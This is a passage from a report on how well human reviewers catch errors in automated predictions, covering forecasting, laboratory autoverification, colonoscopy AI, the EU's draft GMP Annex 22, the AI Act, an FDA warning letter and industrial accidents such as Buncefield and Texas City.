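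Large changes may also help because the original forecast was bad. At the retailer, the planners' downward changes reduced the average error from 40.9 to 28.5 percent, but a forecast that repeated the previous week's sales would have had an error of 24.5 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to the planners, who had only a provisional figure for that week. Even so, much of their apparent contribution there was correcting poor software forecasts. At the manufacturers, the planners' lowered forecasts had an error of 26.6 percent, against 41.4 percent for repeating the previous month's sales, which is stronger evidence that the planners' judgment helped.

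*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found little evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information that the software did not have. Instead, they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues or ones with little predictive value. Their adjustments improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products, though large downward adjustments usually helped. A statistical correction for the planners' typical biases made the adjusted forecasts more accurate.

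A coating-line engineer who knows that the line has just been fitted with a new nozzle has information that the model may lack, and could improve a prediction considerably. But if an engineer changes a prediction from 51 micrometres to 50 because 50 looks more normal, the change is probably not based on any extra information. Requiring a specific reason for every change would help distinguish these cases and let the plant check later which reasons led to better values. None of the four companies collected such reasons effectively.

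### Changing forecasts made by machine learning

Most of the software at the four companies used simple statistical methods. People should have less to correct when a model is more accurate, and the largest field study of machine-learning forecasts is consistent with this. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl analysed 30 million forecasts that an AI company made for a large European grocery retailer. According to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary by Kühne Logistics University in Germany, the planners' changes did not make the forecasts more accurate on average. Large upward changes were common but often inaccurate, while large downward ones were rarer and generally better. A large change is therefore not reliable evidence that the planner knows something important.

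*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a more favourable result from a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. The experiment compared ordering by an algorithm alone with ordering in which merchants could override the forecasts the algorithm used. Allowing overrides raised profit by an average of 4.92 percent. This is better causal evidence than the four companies' records because the experiment measured profit both with and without the option to override.

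The experiment also confirmed that better forecasts do not always produce higher profits. If running out of a part costs a shop much more than storing an extra one, the shop can make the forecast less accurate and still increase profit. A factory faces a similar choice when a thin coating leads to an expensive recall and a thick one wastes a little paint. If the factory has estimates of both costs, it should judge its reviewers by the number and cost of the errors that remain.

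### Blood results that staff never see

Many medical laboratories use *autoverification*, in which software releases test results that meet set criteria and holds the rest for a specialist to review. It is a plausibility check on every result, followed by a deviation review of the ones that fail.

Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026), in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, studied 63,201 blood counts from a hospital in Thailand. The hospital's rules accept a platelet count, for example, if it lies between 130,000 and 500,000 per microlitre and the analyser shows no warning. The researchers trained several models on 80 percent of the results and compared them with the hospital's rules on the other 12,641. Their best model was XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. They set it to catch either 95 or 97.5 percent of the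 results that needed review. The shares in the table follow from the detection and false-alarm rates that they report:

| | Hospital's rules | XGBoost at 95 percent | XGBoost at 97.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all results held for staff | 65 percent | 42 percent | 52 percent |
| Held results that needed review | 42 percent | 70 percent | 58 percent |
| Released results that needed review | 9.8 percent | 2.7 percent | 1.6 percent |

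The model held fewer results than the rules did and let fewer doubtful ones through. Its advantage may be slightly smaller in practice. Two of the three types of model caught almost exactly the target share of doubtful results in the test data, which suggests that the researchers may have used those data to choose the thresholds.

The researchers classed a result as "needed review" if it met any of several predefined criteria, such as immature white cells, clumped platelets or a large difference between the analyser's count of white-cell types and a manual count. Some of these criteria can point to an error, as when clumped platelets make the analyser's platelet count too low, but a result that met them was not necessarily wrong. Immature cells, for example, may be a correct finding in a seriously ill patient. The table therefore does not show what share of the held results staff had to correct.

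The difference from the manual count was a reason for review in 18,703 of the 19,540 doubtful results, but a manual count covers only a sample of cells. If a technician examines 200 white cells, of which 60 percent should be neutrophils (the most common type), the result has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The limit for neutrophils was 5 percent, which is only 3 points if it means 5 percent of the neutrophil count. Some disagreements could therefore come from sampling error in the manual count rather than from the analyser. Because the study treated the manual count as correct, it also cannot show whether the staff's review improved the results.

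Independent staff could answer that question by auditing a random sample of released results and another of results that staff had already reviewed. If the Thai figures are right, a sample of 300 released results would contain about 29 doubtful ones under the hospital's rules and about eight under the model's first setting. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026), a review of AI in clinical chemistry, found that most applications rest on retrospective or internal tests and that studies of working systems are less common, so published audits of this kind are probably scarce.

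The review describes something close to an audit, in which researchers used a model to search a very large set of routine blood results for signs that fluid from a patient's drip had contaminated the sample. The model found cases that laboratories had not recognised at the time. Specialists had also accepted invalid results in the earlier experiment by Demirci and colleagues. Neither finding shows what share of all released results are wrong, because both started from cases that a model had picked out.

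Nearly a third of all results in the Thai study needed review. If that share were 0.5 percent, as on the coating line, the same model at its 95 percent setting would still hold about 19 percent of all results, but only one in 40 of those would need review. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that between 1 and 67 percent of one model's flags for swapped blood samples would be correct, depending on the threshold.

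### Detection after a period with AI

Records can also show whether experts stay good at a task after software starts helping them. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI systems now mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how examinations done without AI changed after four Polish centres introduced such a system.

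The study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 examinations without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the examinations.

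These figures do not prove that the doctors lost skill, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas and the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists changes in the patients, seasonal variation and other trends as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the change. However, if changes in the patients were the whole explanation, the share with detectable adenomas would have had to fall by about a fifth from the months before, which is a large change in so short a time.

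The researchers told The Hospitalist that they were surprised by the larger fall in centres with higher starting rates. Regression to the mean may explain part of this. An unusually high rate in one quarter is often partly due to chance, so it is likely to fall in the next quarter whether or not the centre introduces AI.

The finding still needs replication. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to medical AI. A newer prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, measures the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The Polish study counted adenomas, and not every polyp is an adenoma, so the trial can't reproduce its figures exactly. But the trial follows doctors with different levels of experience, whereas the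 Polish doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

### Rules that require practice

Gan and Gan's model of fading skill predicts that a good automated checker can leave people unprepared for its failure. They compare US rules that require airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators, who also work with extensive automation, to keep practising. A pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. All licensed operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified emergencies.

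Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters more than long experience. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor of how well they handled a manual approach than total flying experience. Another study found that pilots who rely on automation retain their aircraft-control skills better than the mental skills that manual flight requires. The second finding is more worrying for factories because a plant reviewer's work is almost entirely mental.

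Requiring a minimum amount of practice may not be enough. After the 19 Polish doctors began using AI, they still did an average of 34 examinations each without it in three months. They would have easily satisfied a rule like the pilots' three landings, yet their detection rate fell. If the fall was a real loss of skill, counting their unaided examinations would not have revealed it. The reactor operators' annual test is a better model for a plant, if it measures whether people can find errors without the software.

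Organizations may also recommend practice but never check whether it happens. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations and training. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation stayed proficient in manual flight, and could not easily find out how often they flew manually.

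### What an override rate can mean

The *override rate* is the share of predictions that reviewers reject or change. Plants can calculate it from their software logs without taking any measurements. It is an ambiguous measure of human oversight, because it can be low when the model is good or when nobody is paying attention, and high when the model is poor or when people interfere too much.

The override rate depends on the error rate, the reviewer's detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so very different situations can produce the same number. In three invented cases, a reviewer sees 10,000 predictions and overrides 50:

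| Situation | Wrong predictions | Justified overrides | Unjustified overrides | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, attentive reviewer | 50 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Good model, reviewer who overrides at random | 50 | 0 or 1 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Poor model, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 40 | 10 | 160 |

The inattentive reviewer has the highest share of justified overrides (80 percent) because the poor model makes errors that are easy to find. A plant that measured only the overridden parts would rate this reviewer best, even though they miss more than ten times as many errors as the attentive reviewer.

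Workload also affects how often experts change forecasts. The retailer that Fildes and Goodwin studied had four planners and more than 26,000 forecasts a week. Working on nothing else for 40 hours, each planner would have had about 22 seconds per forecast. The low share of changes there is a poor measure of the software's quality, since the software did worse than simply repeating the previous week's sales.

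*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) summarises two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. People reacted more strongly to poor forecasts if they came from AI, perhaps because they had expected more of it. Users at the retailer also made larger changes to AI forecasts than to those of the old model. As forecasts improved, users made smaller changes, so a decline in overrides can be a sign that forecasts are getting better. The findings do not show whether users' changes improved the forecasts.

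To find out what a low override rate means, a plant has to measure some of the parts whose predictions reviewers accepted. If it measures 200 of these parts at random, it has a 74 percent chance of finding no errors with the good model and the attentive reviewer, but only a 4 percent chance with the poor model and the inattentive reviewer. The plant should also measure some of the overridden parts before anyone scraps or recoats them, because otherwise it can't tell how many of the overrides were justified.

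Planted errors can distinguish an attentive reviewer from an inattentive one with fewer cases. If 20 planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones, the attentive reviewer in the table would catch about 14, the inattentive one about four and the random one probably none. The test doesn't measure how often the model is wrong, so a plant also needs the random measurements to find out why its override rate is low.

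## What rules demand, and what inspections and failures have shown

European and US rules for making medicines, and the EU's general law on AI, specify who should oversee a model's output, but they don't set a minimum share of errors that person must catch. A plant can therefore comply without knowing how many wrong predictions its reviewers catch.

### Human review in Europe's draft rules for medicines

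Drug makers must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules. In July 2025 the European Commission began consulting on Annex 22, an addition to its GMP guidelines that deals with AI. The Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* says that inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of medicines inspectorates.

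PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* applies to trained models whose output directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. That clearly includes the near-infrared models that drug makers use to decide whether to release a batch of tablets.

The drafters let human review partly replace testing of the model. A manufacturer may test a model less if it only informs an operator's decision, but must then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, which a process expert approves before testing starts. The manufacturer must also monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process" and keep records of the reviews. Operators may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the manufacturer has tested the model.

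Requiring an operator to review every tablet prediction is very different from requiring a test of every tablet. The operator might review a prediction by looking at a spectrum and a trend chart, whereas testing every tablet would make the predictions largely unnecessary.

In theory, operator review can make up for a smaller test set. By the rule of three, 300 test cases without an error support a claim that fewer than 1 percent of a model's predictions are wrong, while 60 support only a claim of fewer than 5 percent. A manufacturer that stops at 60 and still wants uncaught errors in fewer than 1 percent of predictions needs an operator who catches at least 80 percent of the errors. An operator could show this with 95 percent confidence by finding all of 14 planted errors. But an operator who catches 90 percent of errors would find all 14 less than a quarter of the time, so the manufacturer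 would probably need a test with more planted errors.

The draft doesn't require this calculation. It requires acceptance criteria for the model but not for the operator, and its clause on monitoring operators applies only where the manufacturer has reduced its testing of the model. If a manufacturer tests its model fully and also keeps a reviewer, that clause doesn't require it to check whether the reviewer improves the results.

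Another clause, headed "No decrease", could have a larger effect. A model's acceptance criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so a manufacturer has to know how well its people do the job today. The requirement is sensible, but a model can easily meet it by luck when the test is small. Suppose inspectors find 35 of 50 defects in a test kit, or 70 percent. A model that would catch only 60 percent in the long run still has about a one in ten chance of finding 35 or more. PIC/S asks for a test set large enough to give "adequate statistical confidence" but does not specify a level.

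In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari says monitoring the operator is the harder half of the exchange. Most teams he has worked with have far more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. Makers of injectable medicines are an exception because they already test their inspectors with kits of samples with known defects.

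### Models that learn or generate text

For critical tasks, the draft requires a model to be *static*, meaning that it doesn't learn while in use, and *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Generative AI and large language models should not be used for these tasks. When they are used for other tasks, a qualified person must take responsibility for checking that their outputs are suitable.

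A deterministic model can still report its uncertainty. For example, it can predict 100 milligrams plus or minus 2 every time it receives the same spectrum. The draft calls for manufacturers to log confidence scores where applicable. Repeatable predictions aren't necessarily accurate, because a model with a constant bias makes the same error each time.

The ban on continuous learning can make predictions less accurate. In the Samsung wafer study, a fixed model became far less accurate on one data set than a model that learned from each new measurement. Under the draft, a drug maker could still recalibrate a drifting model, but it would have to document each change and decide whether to test the model again. That is slower, but it stops a faulty instrument from retraining the model unnoticed. In the meantime, the drug maker would have to monitor the model's performance and any drift in its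 inputs.

Industry objected to these exclusions. ISPE, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, asked the drafters to set expectations for learning and probabilistic models in critical uses instead of excluding them. The draft had received about 1,300 comments by the time of a February meeting, and EMA expected to publish a final version by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). Industry associations at the meeting also asked for the option of using language models in critical applications, and the regulators replied that they had no position yet.

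EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to EMA's page *Good manufacturing practice*, the drafting group wanted advice on *guardrails*, controls meant to prevent or contain a model's mistakes. EMA asked experts how much human oversight a manufacturer still needs once guardrails are in place, and whether that oversight is sufficient. It also asked whether such models are unsuitable for some critical decisions, whatever the guardrails and oversight.

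These are the right questions, but the people presenting on them had a stake in the answers. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) has speakers from industry associations leading all six topics, including human oversight. EMA also invited academics and other regulators, who could respond in the discussions.

Dropping the ban might change less than it seems. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that other parts of the draft are hard to reconcile with language models. For instance, a manufacturer must show that the model wasn't trained on the test data, which is difficult if the supplier doesn't disclose what the training data were.

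Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. Its clauses on operators therefore indicate what inspectors are considering but are not yet binding.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

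Article 26 concerns the *deployer*, here the plant. The plant must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

Article 15 of the Act requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, but no article requires a comparable figure for the person overseeing it. Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for such a figure, since even doctors trained in using AI scored lower when its advice was wrong.

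Most of the production predictions described so far would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment or a lift, and that product needs an independent assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk because of its use, and the uses listed in Annex III of the Act include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that shuts a valve when it predicts dangerous pressure in a gas network could be covered. One that predicts the thickness of a coating or checks the print on a shaver normally isn't, even if its errors are expensive. Medicines are not on the Act's list of regulated products, so a model that predicts the content of a tablet does not become high-risk on that basis.

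The boundary of the high-risk category has moved slightly. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 clarifies which systems and safety components fall within it. A plant near the boundary should check the amended text and not rely on summaries of the original. The amendment also postponed the duties, and IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026) gives the latest starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until the duties apply, the Act can't provide evidence about how well mandatory oversight works in factories.

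### A warning letter about unreviewed documents

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has warned a manufacturer for failing to review what an AI produced. It inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic products in Michigan, in October 2025. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, has a section on inappropriate use of AI.

The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, which define how workers make and test each product. The FDA found that the company had violated FDA rules by failing to review these documents adequately for accuracy and compliance. The company had also shipped products without *process validation*, which means showing that a process reliably produces what it should. When inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because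 its AI agent's output had never included it.

If the company resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Such a review would probably have caught an incorrect specification. A missing requirement is harder to catch, because a reviewer can find every sentence of a document correct and still not notice what the document leaves out. To notice the omission, the reviewer would have to know the rules independently or compare the document with a checklist that the AI didn't write.

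The letter is weak evidence about human oversight in general. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. It had little working oversight, so the case can't show how often a competent reviewer would have missed something. The letter also concerns written documents, which a firm produces in small numbers and can review at length, whereas a production line may generate thousands of predictions a day.

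Even so, FDA officials have since applied the principle more widely. The National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes Michael Davis, acting director of the agency's drug centre, as saying that an expert from the quality unit must clear any output from an AI agent before anyone acts on it. The article raises the question of how much review this requires, and whether firms may review less once they have shown that a tool is reliable. Without an answer, quality staff have good reason to review as much as they can, since they may be held responsible for anything they let through.

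A literal reading would be impractical for predicted measurements, because no expert has time to review every part on a line like the coating line. A plant would probably cut the time spent on each prediction, so experts would sign every prediction with very little checking. The letter's examples are procedures and specifications, so it gives no clear basis for extending the duty to every predicted value.

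### Wrong readings that people accepted

Industrial accident investigators have reconstructed in detail how people came to accept wrong automated values. The best-documented cases involve ordinary instruments and predate the use of AI in plants. They are still relevant because judging whether a number on a screen is right is much the same problem for an operator whether a gauge or a neural network produced it.

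At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, petrol overflowed from a storage tank on 11 December 2005 and exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The British regulators who investigated described the causes in *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011). The tank's automatic gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. and kept showing the same level while a pipeline filled the tank. Fuel began to spill at 5:37 a.m. The tank's level alarms used readings from the same gauge, so none sounded.

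The displayed level was believable because it lay well within the normal range, and a limit on sudden jumps would not have flagged it. A test for too little change, like the one Zahumenský proposed for weather stations, could have raised an alarm after an hour, about 90 minutes before the tank overflowed. A mass balance would also have worked, because fuel was flowing in while the displayed level stayed the same.

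The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August. Sometimes supervisors freed it themselves, and at other times contractors came, but nobody identified the cause. Staff repeatedly noticed the fault but treated each occurrence as a separate nuisance. A plant that logs overrides of a model without looking for patterns could make the same mistake.

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators overfilled a tower about 170 feet tall while restarting it. The level instrument showed less than 10 feet of liquid, and falling, when the liquid had reached about 158 feet.

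The instrument estimated the level from the buoyant force on a submerged part, using an assumed density for the liquid. Once the liquid covered that part completely, a further rise no longer changed the force. Heating made the liquid less dense, which reduced the force, so the instrument showed a falling level. Technicians had also calibrated it with outdated density data. The instrument was in effect a simple model used outside the conditions for which it was valid, and its output did not indicate this.

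Here, too, comparing inflow with outflow would have exposed the error, but the control system showed the two flows on separate screens and didn't calculate how much liquid was in the tower. The operators were also probably tired after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Telling them to pay more attention would have been a poor remedy, because the screen in front of them lacked the evidence they needed.

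These cases are well documented because they ended in disaster, so they can't be used to estimate how often wrong readings get past operators. They do confirm that checks sharing a sensor aren't independent and can all be disabled at once, a point otherwise supported mainly by theory.

Bhandari describes a client's recent AI case in Pharmaceutical Online, though the article is not an investigation report. The client, a European drug maker, used an AI tool to classify *deviations*, which in drug manufacturing are departures from an approved procedure. The tool read a description of each incident and proposed a risk level. Each proposal looked reasonable to the quality team, which approved it.

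When Bhandari and the company compared several months of results by site, they noticed that the tool always rated one site's deviations medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When words from the training data, such as "sterile", were missing, the tool gave a low or medium rating, even to some events that should have been rated high-risk. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

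Reviewers might have caught some of these errors if they had judged each incident before seeing the tool's rating. But sorting the results by site revealed the cause without extra review of individual incidents. Bhandari doesn't report how many classifications were wrong, so the case gives no error rate or detection rate.

### The dispute over mandatory review

Regulators require human oversight because they regard a competent person with the authority to intervene as a safeguard. But the technology-policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on public bodies' use of algorithms and argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them.

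Green also argues that an ineffective requirement can be worse than none. If a law permits a flawed system provided that a person supervises it, the supervision makes the system look acceptable without making it safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can also blame the person who approved the output. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to present evidence that people can carry out the proposed oversight. The public could then review that justification.

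Annex 22 is open to this criticism because it lets a manufacturer test a model less if a person reviews its output. If that person catches few errors, the manufacturer has reduced testing in exchange for a review that gives little protection. Monitoring the operator's performance answers Green's criticism only if it measures how well the operator detects errors, rather than counting completed training courses and signed forms.

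A plant, however, can obtain the evidence that Green asks for by measuring the part, and can correct its arrangements when the evidence is bad. Many of the government decisions that concern Green cannot be checked this way. If a judge refuses bail, for instance, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar argument about oversight in general. He accepts that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, but proposes designing institutions to allow for this instead of giving up on oversight.

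A person can also be useful without catching most individual errors. Someone has to decide to stop the line when a supplier delivers the wrong paint or a sensor behaves strangely, and nobody can list all such events in advance. An operator who misses 80 percent of isolated errors might still notice by mid-morning that a whole batch looks odd. It would therefore be a mistake to require evidence of a high detection rate before a plant may appoint such an operator. But people may also fail to fix problems they could act on, as at Buncefield, where a known gauge fault was left unresolved.

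The blame argument is weaker when the law holds the company responsible. In its letter, the FDA told Purolea's owner that she was responsible for the quality of the company's drugs. But inside a company, a manager can still blame a reviewer who had 30 seconds and no useful evidence.

Green's demand is therefore most justified when a plant accepts a less accurate or less tested model because people will review its predictions. The plant should then show what its reviewers catch before it relies on them. If the model has passed a full test and review is an additional safeguard, the plant can reasonably start without this evidence and collect it during operation.

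### A control on paper and a control in use

Financial auditors have long distinguished between a control's design and its operation, which are easily confused in this debate. A *control* is any procedure meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a manager's review of invoices. Its *design* is adequate if it would do so when suitable people carry it out as described. Its *operation* is effective if people actually carry it out that way. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies, requires tests of both in its standard AS 2201. It also requires auditors to consider whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence, which is nearly the same wording as in Article 26 of the AI Act.

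A review on the coating line has a design fault if the engineer sees only the predicted thickness, because a wrong prediction looks the same as a correct one. More training or better records would not fix this. If the engineer also sees the pressure trace, the design may be sound, but the review could still fail in operation if the engineer approves 50 parts in two minutes.

The design of the Buncefield depot included a switch, independent of the gauge, that should have stopped the flow when a tank was nearly full, even if the gauge stuck. The regulators found that the switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The people who installed and operated it did not understand this, and after a test they left it unable to work.

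In a 2013 practice alert, the accounting board warned auditors that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review operates effectively. Auditors get better evidence by *reperformance*, which means repeating the control themselves and comparing the results.

When prediction errors are rare, an auditor who checks an engineer's reviews by repeating them needs to choose the sample carefully. If the auditor repeats 60 randomly chosen reviews of ordinary coating-line predictions, probably none of the predictions will be wrong, so the auditor will agree with every approval and learn almost nothing about whether the engineer can catch an error. Reviews of flagged parts make a better sample. The auditor should also have those parts measured, since the same pressure trace could mislead both the engineer and the auditor.
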